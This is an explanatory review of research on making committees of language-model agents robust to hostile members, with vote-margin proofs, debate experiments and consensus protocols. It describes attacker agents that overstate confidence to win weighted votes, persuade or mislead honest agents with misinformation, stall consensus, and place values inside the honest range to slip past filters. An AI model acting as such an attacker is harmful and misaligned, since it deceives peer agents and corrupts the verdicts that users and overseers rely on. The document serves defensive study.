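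When at least five of the eight honest members agree, their verdict leads by at least two honest votes. Two attackers can then force at most a tie, which a minimum margin of 1 rejects. With that minimum, perfect attackers could have caused a mismatch on these claims in at most four rounds, or 8%. Each mismatch would have required an honest split of 4–3–1, or an honest tie at 4–4–0 or 3–3–2 that the fixed order resolved against the attackers. This limit is a better argument for a minimum of 1 than the observed count of zero mismatches, because it doesn't depend on the attackers' skill, but it applies only to these honest votes.

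By the same reasoning, attackers who only wanted to cause aborts would have left a commit rate between 40% and 64% at a minimum margin of 3. They could not have blocked the 40% of rounds in which the honest agents were unanimous, and the rushing attackers already limited commits to 64%. At a minimum of 1, the range is 64% to 88%. The lower end comes from the 32 rushing rounds in which an entirely honest group led by three or more, since two votes cannot erase such a lead.

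For this committee, the choice between 1 and 3 depends on how a user weighs the risk removed by the stricter setting against the correct reports lost. The stricter setting removes a risk that could have affected at most four of the fifty claims, but it lost eight or fourteen correct reports of the honest plurality, and determined attackers could have made it lose more.

### Weighting votes by confidence

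Every submission also contained a confidence score, and a designer might hope to settle close votes by giving confident agents more weight. On these claims that was the least reliable of the rules compared here:

| Rule | Commits, static / rushing | Mismatches, static / rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted vote | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Certified vote, no minimum lead | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
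| Certified vote, minimum lead of 1 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Original protocol | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Strict test of reasoning, no fallback | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.02 / 0.02 |

The weighted vote returned a verdict on all fifty claims, and in each mode six of those verdicts (12%) were mismatches. Xu and Ounis give a 95% interval of 4% to 22% for this rate.

Attackers can exploit confidence weights by overstating their confidence. Suppose five honest agents vote "insufficient evidence" and three vote "support", each with a confidence of 0.6. The weighted totals are 3.0 and 1.8. Two attackers who vote "support" with a confidence of 1.0 raise the second total to 3.8 and win, whereas a plain count would be tied at 5–5. For this reason, Lee, Yun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, criticize existing methods for relying on self-reported confidence.

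Honest agents can produce a mismatch on their own if a minority is more confident than the majority. For example, three agents with confidence 0.9 have a total weight of 2.7, which beats the 2.5 of five agents with confidence 0.5. The recorded results suggest that this happened at least once. With rushing attackers, the average share of attackers in the group that won the weighted vote was only 2.3%. A verdict that is not the honest plurality has at most four honest backers, so a single attacker would make up at least a fifth of its group. If all six mismatches had involved an attacker, the average over fifty rounds would have been at least 2.4%, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

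A version of the margin theorem holds for weighted votes. If no weight can exceed 1, f attackers can add at most f to any total, so a verdict that leads by more than f in total weight also leads in the weight given by honest agents. But the verdict with the most honest weight may have fewer honest supporters than its rival. The margin is also harder to reach, because an honest agent who reports a confidence of 0.6 adds only 0.6 to a total, while f attackers can still add f.

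The last row of the table gives results for a version of the protocol that tested whether strict agreement about reasons could replace a lead in votes. It looked for a core among all the submissions, whatever their verdict, allowed a narrower angle of about 32 degrees, and aborted if it found no core. It answered only about half the claims and still had one mismatch in each mode.

### A hundred claims and four models

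Xu and Ounis repeated the experiment on a hundred claims with four models, again with ten agents and f = 2. They changed only the model behind the agents, not the prompts or the protocol's settings.

| Model | Commits, static / rushing | Mismatches, static / rushing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
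| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

There were eight mismatches in 800 rounds, and the commit rates are within five percentage points of each other. The protocol's behavior evidently does not depend on a peculiarity of GPT-4o mini. Llama had three static mismatches, which are too few to show that it is worse than the other models.

These results do not measure how often the other models meet the strict condition, because they come from the original settings, which had no minimum margin on the main route. Some of the eight mismatches may be ties that the repair would have caught, and others may be narrow wins such as 5–4–1, which only a higher minimum would stop. GPT-4o's commit rate of 0.96 could reflect frequent leads of three or more, or many leads of one or two. On the fifty claims, raising the minimum to 3 cut the commit rate with rushing attackers from 0.92 to 0.64, and nobody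 could have predicted the size of that drop from the 0.92 alone.

All four models are more than a year old. Stronger models might agree more often on what the evidence shows, which would widen the margins, but they might also be better attackers. The experiment provides no way to tell which effect would be larger, because in each run the attackers and the honest agents improved together.

### What fifty claims can establish

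Xu and Ounis warn that finding no mismatches in fifty rushing rounds is weak evidence of safety, and they give 0.058 as a 95% upper bound on the true mismatch rate. This is the one-sided bound, the solution of (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05. Elsewhere they follow the usual convention of a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. Here the upper end of that interval is about 0.071, so a mismatch rate of one round in fifteen is still compatible with the data.

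Even that bound makes a minimum margin of 1 look safer than the data support, because a mismatch was impossible in most of the fifty rounds. Among rounds with a lead of 1 or 2, there were no mismatches in the eight static rounds or the fourteen rushing rounds, which gives two-sided upper bounds on the mismatch rate of about 37% and 23%. Pooling the modes would add little evidence, because the honest votes are the same in both.

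The published tables also contain intervals that run from 0.00 to 0.00. These come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed rounds to estimate how much a rate varies. If the observed rounds contain no mismatches, neither will any resample, so the interval has zero width however few rounds there were. For the hundred-claim runs with no mismatches, the exact two-sided upper bound on the mismatch rate is about 3.6%. Bringing that bound below 1% would require about 370 claims with no mismatches.

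Comparisons between protocols are no more precise. Xu and Ounis estimate that they would need between 780 and 2,000 claims to detect a difference of 0.02 in commit rates, and that fifty claims can reveal a difference of about 0.04. The estimate for fifty claims looks optimistic. Only claims on which the two protocols behave differently count in a paired comparison. Even if all of these favor the same protocol, an exact two-sided test requires six of them to reach the 5% level, which is a difference of 0.12 in a sample of fifty. Xu and Ounis have withdrawn an earlier statement that the certified vote was uniformly safer than their protocol, because that statement rested on one claim.

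None of this affects comparisons between minimum margins, where a stricter rule commits only in rounds that the looser one also accepts. The strict rule certainly lost eight static rounds that the looser one accepted, but it is uncertain how far that figure carries over to other claims. The exact interval for the share lost runs from about 7% to 29%.

The comparison between the two attack modes is also confounded by technique. Static attackers used each of the four techniques 25 times. Rushing attackers chose their target after reading the honest votes, which changed the mix to 29 reversed claims, 9 omissions, 41 false causes and 21 inventions. The first version of the paper gave the balanced figures for both modes, and the revision corrects this. The drop in commits from 0.72 to 0.64 at a margin of 3 may reflect the change in techniques as well as the attackers' knowledge of the votes.

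The intervals account for the choice of claims but not for how the results might vary if the same agents answered the same claims again. Every agent in a run also used the same model, though with different prompts. He and Yu list shared weights, training data, prompts, sources and tools as reasons nominally separate agents may fail together. A shared model may have made the honest agents agree more than a mixed group would, in which case the measured margins are too favorable. Using five prompts for one model may also create disagreement that a better-designed committee would avoid. Xu and Ounis leave committees with several models in one round to future work.

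Xu and Ounis tuned the angle and the fallback rule on twenty claims that do not appear in the sets of fifty or a hundred. This strengthens the results, because they did not fit the protocol to the rounds on which they tested it.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these vote counts. The closest recent work, *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (November 2026), analyzes the margins of nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question. Its votes come from a probability model in which workers sometimes share a failure, and it examines whether the majority is right. It therefore does not measure how often a committee's lead exceeds its fault bound or how often a smaller lead misrepresents the honest agents.

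No operator of a deployed committee appears to have published its margins either, although operators could easily log them because they are visible in every round. The mismatch rate is also missing, and it is harder to measure because it requires knowing which agents are attackers. Researchers know this in an experiment because they placed the two attackers themselves, but an operator would remove any attacker it identified, so it would not know which of the remaining agents were attackers.

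## Experiments in which agents influence one another before voting

The margin theorem applies to the votes honest agents cast, however they reached them. In the climate committee, the honest agents' submissions were the same whatever the attackers did. Many committees instead use *multi-agent debate*, in which members read one another's answers and may revise their own before voting. A hostile member can then try to sway honest members with arguments, in addition to casting its own vote.

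Suppose f = 2 and five of eight honest agents initially favor "insufficient evidence", while three favor "support". Two hostile votes can at most force a tie. If the attackers also persuade two of the five to switch, "support" wins by 7–3, and its margin of 4 satisfies even the strict rule. The theorem still holds because five of the eight honest agents voted "support", although only three of the eight favored it before the discussion.

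### How much persuasion adds to the required lead

Let k be the number of honest agents who change their verdict during the discussion, and let h₀ be the honest count for a verdict beforehand. An agent who moves from v to the winner w takes one vote from v and gives one to w, which changes the lead by two. No other switch changes it by more. Therefore

h₀(w) − h₀(v) ≥ h(w) − h(v) − 2k ≥ m − f − 2k,

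where the last step comes from the margin theorem. The winner is certain to have been the honest plurality before the discussion if

m > f + 2k.

This assumes that all votes arrive. If some are missing, the committee must add their number, n − N, to the right-hand side.

No smaller lead will do, provided that the winner has at least f + k votes. Its voters could include all f Byzantine agents and k honest agents who came from the runner-up. If m ≤ f + 2k, the runner-up was then level or ahead among honest agents before they talked. For the committee of ten with f = 2, the requirement quickly becomes severe:

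| Honest agents who switch (k) | Smallest safe margin | Closest safe count | Honest views beforehand, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6–3–1 | 4–3–1 |
| 1 | 5 | 7–2–1 | 4–3–1 |
| 2 | 7 | 8–1–1 | 4–3–1 |
| 3 | 9 | 10–0–0 | 5–3–0 |

If four honest agents may have switched, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because the honest agents could have started at 4–4.

The condition m > f + 2k counts k twice because all k persuaded agents could originally have favored the runner-up. Treating them as extra Byzantine agents would give m > f + k, which guarantees that the winner leads among the honest agents who never changed their minds but does not account for the persuaded agents' original views.

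Attackers who have persuaded nobody can still vote for the runner-up. If all n − f honest agents agree, the margin is then n − 2f, so a commit is guaranteed only if

n > 3f + 2k.

Ten agents with f = 2 can allow for one switch on this basis. Allowing for two requires at least eleven agents.

The protocol cannot determine k from the final votes. If it recorded everyone's verdict before the discussion, it can apply the original theorem to that record and doesn't need k. A committee that counts only the votes cast after the discussion needs the larger threshold, which requires a justified limit on k.

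### How many honest agents change their answer

Published estimates of switching vary by a factor of ten. The lowest come from *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran debates among five GPT-4o agents, one to three of them hostile. The agents usually had one round to revise their answers. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. This maximum occurred when three hostile agents all promoted the same answer.

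The attacks changed the final answer more often than this suggests. Of the tasks that the group answered correctly without an attack, one hostile agent made the final answer wrong in 14.8%, two colluding agents in 17.0%, and three in 28.3%. In these groups, a separate language model, the orchestrator, read the five responses and wrote the final answer instead of counting votes.

In one transcript, the two honest agents correctly named *Avatar* as the highest-grossing film, while three attackers insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. After the discussion, the honest agents answered "inconclusive" and "ambiguous", and the orchestrator followed the attackers. In a vote, an honest agent that gave up the correct answer without adopting the false one would move the lead by one instead of two, but a measure that counted only switches to the attackers' answer would miss this change.

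Stronger models were harder to mislead. With three colluding attackers, the share of correct final answers that became wrong fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The attackers also used the stronger model in these runs.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put twelve open-weight models under heavier pressure by showing each one seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed in 40.8% of trials, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

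The peers' labels also affected the model's answers. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong blue majority in 16.4% of trials and a wrong green majority in 4.2%, although the colors meant nothing. An attacker who can choose how it appears to others may therefore gain influence without a better argument. Having the model reason before answering removed most of the labels' effect.

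A third experiment followed debates over five rounds. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, used three agents and told one to defend a plausible wrong answer. They recorded how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong after all the honest agents had started right:

| Honest agents and test | No attacker | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% |
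| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, scientific problems | 0.4% | 7.3% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the first covers three honest agents and the second only two. Having fewer agents who could change their minds would tend to lower the second figure, so the table probably understates the attacker's effect. Each figure is also a percentage of debates, not of agents. With two honest agents per debate, a rate of 30.8% means that between 15.4% and 30.8% of honest agents ended up wrong, depending on how often both were wrong in the same debate.

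The highest figure comes from a setting in which agents could not check what they heard. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories. Each agent had received only part of the evidence, and one malicious agent had received misinformation. The misinformation appeared in the conclusions of 37.4% of the normal agents. GPT-4.1 recognized all of these falsehoods when it had the complete article. Repeating a false detail also differs from changing a verdict, so 37.4% is only a rough guide to k.

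Applied to a committee with eight honest agents, these rates give the following averages:

| Experiment | Honest agents affected | Average among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, up to three attackers among five | at most 3.3% | at most 0.3 |
| Soffer and colleagues, seven wrong peers, with reasoning | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| Soffer and colleagues, seven wrong peers, without reasoning | 13.3% | 1.1 |
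| Nilayam and colleagues, GPT-4.1, scientific problems | 3.7–7.3% | 0.3–0.6 |
| Nilayam and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 15–31% | 1.2–2.5 |
| *The Deliberative Illusion*, partial evidence | 37.4% | 3.0 |

None of these experiments used two attackers among ten agents, so the last column is an extrapolation. It also gives averages, whereas the f + 2k rule needs a value of k that the number of switches rarely exceeds. If each of the eight agents switched independently with probability 3.26%, more than one would switch in about 3% of rounds. Setting k = 1 might then be acceptable, and the committee would need a lead of five. At a probability of 13.3%, more than two would switch in about 8% of rounds, so keeping the risk below 5% means setting k = 3 and requiring a unanimous vote. If switches cluster on difficult questions, rounds with many switches would be more common than this calculation suggests.

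Most of these attackers followed fairly simple instructions, so a capable attacker could probably do more damage than the table shows. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one hostile agent trained to persuade cut the accuracy of a four-agent debate from 69% to 25%.

### Changes of mind without an attacker

Agents can also switch answers without an attacker's influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents that reconsidered a question without seeing any other answers changed 37% of their answers on one benchmark and 39% on another. Of the answers that stayed the same in that test, about 29% changed to a peer's answer when the agents could see their peers' choices. The wording of the request also mattered, as agents changed 8.8% of their answers when simply asked for the answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

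The f + 2k rule has to allow for all these changes, because any of them can make the final vote differ from the original one. To count the switches an attacker caused, an experimenter must subtract those that would have happened anyway.

Honest agents can also mislead one another. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated as judges. When they initially disagreed, incorrect reasoning from its peers swayed the correct judge in 35–40% of cases. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open-weight models on seven datasets and found that agreement among peers was much more likely to mislead a model that was right than to correct one that was wrong.

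*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested prompts that included a payoff for each correct answer. These prompts did not significantly reduce the number of agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases the number rose.

### Whether agents can settle on an answer by talking

Some designs let the agents talk until they agree instead of counting their votes. Berdoz and colleagues tested this with a game that has no correct answer. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposes a number, explains its choice, reads the other proposals and then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop or after fifty rounds. It succeeds if every honest agent holds the same number and at least one honest agent started with it.

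Even without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of the games succeeded. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents that Byzantine agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. In most failures the game ran out of time, and the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. These Byzantine agents were weaker than those in the classical theorems because they had to send the same message to everyone.

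The stopping rule probably accounts for some of the stalls. With three or four Byzantine agents, the group has eleven or twelve members, so the two-thirds needed to stop is eight votes in either case. The Byzantine agents were instructed that voting to continue was usually best, and if none of them votes to stop, all eight honest agents must do so in the same round.

Stalling is less harmful than publishing a false verdict, but the game gives little evidence about how easily attackers can replace one verdict with another. In about 56% of games, the eight honest agents all start with different numbers, so there is no honest plurality to overturn. In most of the others, the plurality is a single pair of agents with the same number. The honest agents also have no evidence or other reason to prefer one number to another.

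### Discarding extreme values

Anand and Pappas used a similar game in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, with fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B. By the classical bound, some algorithm would let them agree despite up to seven Byzantine agents. The prompted agents often failed with far fewer. In one set of experiments, they agreed in seven of ten trials with no Byzantine agents, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help.

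Agreement improved greatly when ordinary software filtered the proposals before the models saw them. The filter works as follows:

1. Each agent collects the numbers proposed in the previous round.
2. The software sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It removes the f lowest and the f highest.
4. The model sees only the remaining numbers and makes its next proposal.

Suppose f = 2 and the proposals are 0, 17, 19, 20, 22, 23, 25, 27 and 50, where 0 and 50 come from Byzantine agents. The filter removes 0, 17, 27 and 50, leaving numbers between 19 and 25. It discards two honest proposals along with the two Byzantine ones, but the remaining numbers are closer together.

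A Byzantine agent's number can survive the filter only if it lies within the range of the honest proposals. If one survives, the filter has removed f numbers at least as high. At most f − 1 of those can come from the other Byzantine agents, so at least one honest proposal is at least as high as the surviving number. The same argument applies at the lower end.

With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten trials in the settings above with two or four Byzantine agents. They also agreed every time when the software assumed six Byzantine agents but there were actually none, two or four. This is useful because a designer will rarely know the exact number. However, the attackers had instructions to push toward the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

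This method works for numbers but not for verdicts. Suppose a designer orders the verdicts as "refute", "insufficient evidence" and "support", and ten honest agents split 4–3–3. With f = 2, the filter removes two votes from each end and leaves 2–3–1. "Insufficient evidence" now leads, although "refute" had the most honest votes and there was no attacker. Agents that choose among verdicts need another way to decide which messages to discard.

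### Choosing the most confident answer

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed CP-WBFT, a protocol that favors confident agents. Each agent's answer has a confidence score, which comes either from asking the agent or from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. Each agent first adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident. The protocol then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

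Zheng and colleagues report that, with the probe, a group of seven agents answered every question correctly even when six were Byzantine. The classical limit is two. But each test used only ten questions, which the researchers had selected because strong models answered them correctly and weak models often did not. The "Byzantine" language-model agents were only weaker models, which make mistakes but don't lie about their confidence, so the result doesn't contradict the classical theorems.

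A single attacker can defeat the version that relies on reported confidence. Suppose six honest agents give the same answer with a confidence of 0.95, and one attacker gives a different answer with a confidence of 1.0. If all agents can see one another's messages, the six honest agents adopt the attacker's answer in the first step. Even if they didn't, the attacker's answer would win on average confidence. Adding honest agents doesn't help, because an answer's average confidence does not increase with the number of agents who support it.

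Lee and colleagues tested this weakness with four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one attacker that always reported a confidence of 1.0. The strong agents ran on GPT-4o mini and the weak ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a hundred competition mathematics problems, CP-WBFT reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50% when all the agents could communicate. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the average accuracy of groups of open-weight models fell from 62% to zero.

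### Self-Anchored Consensus

The alternative that Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Self-Anchored Consensus, makes each agent judge the others' answers for itself. Every agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds, which was six in the experiments:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbors, the agents with which it can communicate.
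2. It scores each neighbor's answer itself and ignores any confidence the neighbor reports.
3. Among the answers that it scores below its own, it discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to F of them.
4. It writes a new answer using its current one and the answers that remain.

F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbors that any reliable agent may have. It counts honest but unreliable agents as well as attackers, so it is a broader limit than the f in the margin theorem.

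The network must be *(F + 1)-robust*, which doesn't require every agent to communicate with every other. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbors outside its own group. That agent can then discard F messages and still hear from someone outside its group. Lee and colleagues show that under this condition, at least one agent's information can always reach all the others, even after every agent has discarded F messages.

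They also show that any answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The filter removes F answers, so if a Byzantine answer survives, at least one of those removed came from a reliable agent and scored no higher. However, the agent's own language model assigns the scores. If that model tends to give false arguments high scores, the guarantee still holds but offers little protection.

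A fully connected network of seven agents meets the condition for F = 3. This does not conflict with the classical limit of two faulty agents among seven, because Self-Anchored Consensus does not guarantee that the agents finish with the same answer.

In the tests with false confidence scores, it did much better than CP-WBFT. The following figures show how often the majority answer among honest agents was correct after the discussion, with ranges covering different networks:

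| Test and strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% |

The first three rows used one attacker and two weak agents. The last row used three attackers and four honest agents, and there discussion introduced errors even under the better protocol. On this competition test, all four honest agents solved every problem before they communicated. Their lead of at least four votes exceeded f = 3, so a plain vote at that point would have been right every time. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the honest majority was wrong on about one problem in fifteen.

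The protocol also requires more model calls than a plain vote. Running n agents for T rounds takes n(1 + 2T) calls, so seven agents and six rounds need 91, compared with seven for a plain vote. Lee and colleagues tested only one type of attacker, which repeated stored answers from a weaker model. They warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

### How large a weighted lead must be

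A protocol can give some agents more weight without using average confidence. Suppose it fixes each agent's weight before the vote and adds up the weights behind every verdict. Let W be the combined weight of the f heaviest agents, which is the most that f attackers can hold. By the same argument as for equal votes, the winner is certain to lead in honest weight if its lead in total weight, M, satisfies

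M > W.

When every agent has a weight of 1, W equals f and the rule is the original one. If one of ten agents has a weight of 3, another has a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 1, then W is 5 when f = 2. The lead must exceed 5 out of a total of 13, whereas with equal weights it must exceed 2 out of 10. Unequal weights increase W as a share of the total if some of the f heaviest agents weigh more than average. Unequal weights may still be worthwhile if the heavy agents are harder to corrupt, but then the designer should calculate W from the agents an attacker could plausibly control.

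Each honest agent who is persuaded to switch verdicts adds twice its weight to the required margin. If those agents have a combined weight of K, the condition for recovering the verdict that had the most honest weight before the discussion is M > W + 2K. Persuading one agent with a large weight can therefore help an attacker more than persuading several with small weights.

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network that weights votes by reputation and requires a successful vote to have at least (2f + 1)/n of the total weight. With seven agents and f = 2, that is five-sevenths, so any two successful votes overlap by at least three-sevenths of the total weight. The overlap is guaranteed to include an honest agent only if the two Byzantine agents together hold less than three-sevenths. The proof assumes a limit on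 their combined weight, but an attacker that behaves well until it has earned a high reputation could push them over that limit, even with no more than f attackers.

### Separating the agents that answer from those that judge

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer the question and evaluator agents score the answers. The workers cannot read one another's answers, so none can persuade another and k is zero among them. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. For each answer, the system then finds the *geometric median* of these sets of scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This limits how far a minority of dishonest evaluators can shift the result. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

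DecentLLMs chose the right answer on 71 of 100 questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two leader-based methods, which they simulated by assuming which answer the leader would propose. Neither method was a plain vote among the workers, so the experiment does not show whether scoring answers is better than counting votes.

An honest majority of evaluators did not always produce a correct answer. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were up to six Byzantine evaluators, but chose the attacker's answer when there were seven. The geometric median limits how far dishonest scores can move the result, but even a limited shift can change which answer ranks first.

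DecentLLMs also has a different aim from voting validity. It looks for the best answer, which may have come from a single worker, so it doesn't guarantee the honest plurality's answer. Its choice depends on the evaluators, which can misjudge answers. In the same example, they gave one incorrect answer a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one 55.6.

### Voting before or after the discussion

The main argument for voting first is that the original margin rule then applies. If honest agents choose their verdicts before they see anyone else's, attackers cannot persuade them, and a lead of more than f is sufficient. Voting first also takes much less computation than several rounds of debate.

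Discussion may itself produce a large vote margin. *POIROT* (2026) studied committees that had to identify which agent had caused a failure, and compared votes by the same kinds of committee before and after members read one another's reports. On a financial-trading benchmark, 60–92% of the agents changed their votes. With DeepSeek, the share of unanimous committees rose from 0% to 55%, but accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. A margin check would have passed many more of the later, less accurate votes.

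With another model on the same benchmark, the share of individual votes that were correct rose from 31% to 35%, but the committees' accuracy fell by 12.7 points. Slightly better votes help a committee little if its members now make the same mistakes. On a second benchmark, about rehabilitation, accuracy changed much less, by −5.3 to +1.3 points.

A unanimous final vote also does not show that every agent has accepted the reasons for it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used a tool for reading a model's internal activity to study agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models tested, some of these agents still represented the premise behind their original answer. This is a reason to keep the first votes, although it does not establish that the agents still believed the premise.

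Voting after discussion gives agents a chance to correct mistakes. If only one agent notices a decisive passage, the others can't take it into account unless they hear about it before voting. The model in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) predicts that discussion can correct a wrong initial majority if members voice their disagreement often enough, and that the benefit shrinks as they withhold more of it.

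Nilayam and colleagues saw a large benefit when the group included an honest agent running on a different model. Three Llama 3.1 70B agents finished a debate on hard mathematics with 42% accuracy. When an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them, the honest agents' accuracy was 71% if the replacement was honest and 22% if it was hostile. In groups that already contained one hostile Llama agent, including an honest gpt-oss-120b agent reduced the share of debates in which an initially correct honest agent went wrong from 30.8% to 6.1%.

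Debate among similar agents seems to help less. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), the average accuracy of agents running on a small Qwen model rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions over five rounds of debate, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On most of the other tests, it declined or hardly changed.

A committee can use both methods if it records sealed votes first. If the first vote has a margin above f, the committee can commit the result immediately. Otherwise, it can hold a discussion and vote again, and the published record should show which vote decided the verdict. As with any repeated vote, the guarantee then covers only the honest votes cast in the second vote.

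This arrangement lets attackers force a discussion on the questions where persuading one or two agents matters most. With f = 2, they can keep the first margin at or below 2 whenever the honest gap is 4 or less. If such attacks are a serious risk, the committee can send close votes to a person instead. Discussion may be worth the risk if honest mistakes are the greater concern, especially when the agents run on different models and can all check the evidence themselves.

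## Measurements of shared failures: whether f bounds the bad votes

The margin theorem and its variants hold only while at most f agents are Byzantine. The climate committee met this condition because Xu, Ounis and colleagues placed exactly two attackers among the ten agents. The operator of a real committee has to justify f another way, usually by arguing that agents fail separately.

Suppose each of ten agents goes bad in 5% of rounds, either because an attacker controls it or because it misreads the question. If the failures are independent, more than two agents go bad in about 1.2% of rounds, and f = 2 looks reasonable. If one shared weakness causes all the failures, all ten agents go bad in the same 5% of rounds. Both cases average half a bad agent per round, and an operator who tracks only each agent's failure rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

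Most committees probably fall in between. Suppose a shared cause makes all ten agents fail in 1% of rounds, and separate failures bring each agent's total failure rate to 5%. More than two agents fail in about 1.6% of rounds. Raising f to 3 removes most of the risk from separate failures, but the total risk cannot fall below 1%. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu prove a general version of this lower bound. If a group of similar agents is large enough to certify a result by itself, the chance of a bad certificate is at least the chance that the whole group fails together, which adding more copies of the same agent does not reduce.

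### Agents that obey the protocol and reason wrongly

An agent that misreads the evidence still counts as honest under the margin theorem, so its mistake does not count toward f. He and Yu call this an *epistemic fault*. The agent proves its identity, answers on time, signs only one vote and follows every rule, but its judgment is wrong. In their example, every reviewer on a committee sees the same evidence about a request to give a software account write access to a production system. A quorum approves the request, although the change breaks a rule meant to isolate the system's controls.

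He and Yu add two limits to f. The limit e is the largest number of honest agents that will approve the same bad change, except with some small probability chosen in advance. The limit u is the largest number of honest agents that will fail to approve a good change, for example because they reject it, abstain or answer too late, again except with a small probability. If a certificate needs q signatures, three conditions follow:

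- q > f + e, so that a bad change cannot obtain a certificate;
- q > (n + f)/2, so that two conflicting certificates cannot both form;
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a good change can obtain a certificate even if the Byzantine agents refuse to sign.

With n = 10, f = 2, e = 3 and u = 1, only the threshold q = 7 works. If the agents are more alike and e rises to 5, the first condition requires eight signatures while the third allows only seven, so no threshold works. The second condition does not involve e, because an agent that reasons wrongly still signs only one result.

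He and Yu prove these conditions but report no experiment. Their worked example compares two committees of seven with f = 1. The single-model committee has e = 5 and u = 2, which leaves no workable threshold, while the mixed committee has e = 2 and u = 1, which leaves only q = 5. They made up these values to illustrate the calculation, so the example is not evidence that mixing models lowers e.

The margin theorem extends in a similar way. Suppose that, besides the f Byzantine agents, up to e honest agents have a defect, such as a corrupted document. Call the remaining agents sound, and let s(w) and s(v) be their votes for the winner w and any rival v. At most f + e of the winner's votes come from agents that are not sound, so

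s(w) − s(v) ≥ m − (f + e).

If the vote margin m is greater than f + e, the winner is the plurality choice among the sound agents. With f = 2 and e = 2, this requires a margin of at least five, as in a 7–2–1 vote.

The sound agents may still disagree or be mistaken. If e instead covers every honest agent that votes for a wrong answer, the sound agents are right by definition, and any verdict with more than f + e votes must be correct. This is He and Yu's first condition, which needs no margin but assumes much more about the agents.

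Allowing for e also makes commits harder to guarantee. If all the sound agents agree, they cast n − f − e votes, and the others can put f + e votes on a rival. The margin then exceeds f + e only if

n > 3(f + e).

He and Yu reach the same bound by treating the mistaken agents as Byzantine, an assumption they call deliberately pessimistic for their own certificates. With ten agents and f = 2, the bound allows at most e = 1.

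An operator can estimate e by giving the committee questions with known answers and counting how many agents fail together. If the count never exceeds the proposed limit in 59 questions, the operator can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit on fewer than 5% of similar questions. Lowering the 5% to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 questions. The estimate covers only questions like those in the test, and an attacker may choose unusual ones. The estimate should expire after about 30 days, according to He and Yu, and immediately if a model, document collection or tool changes.

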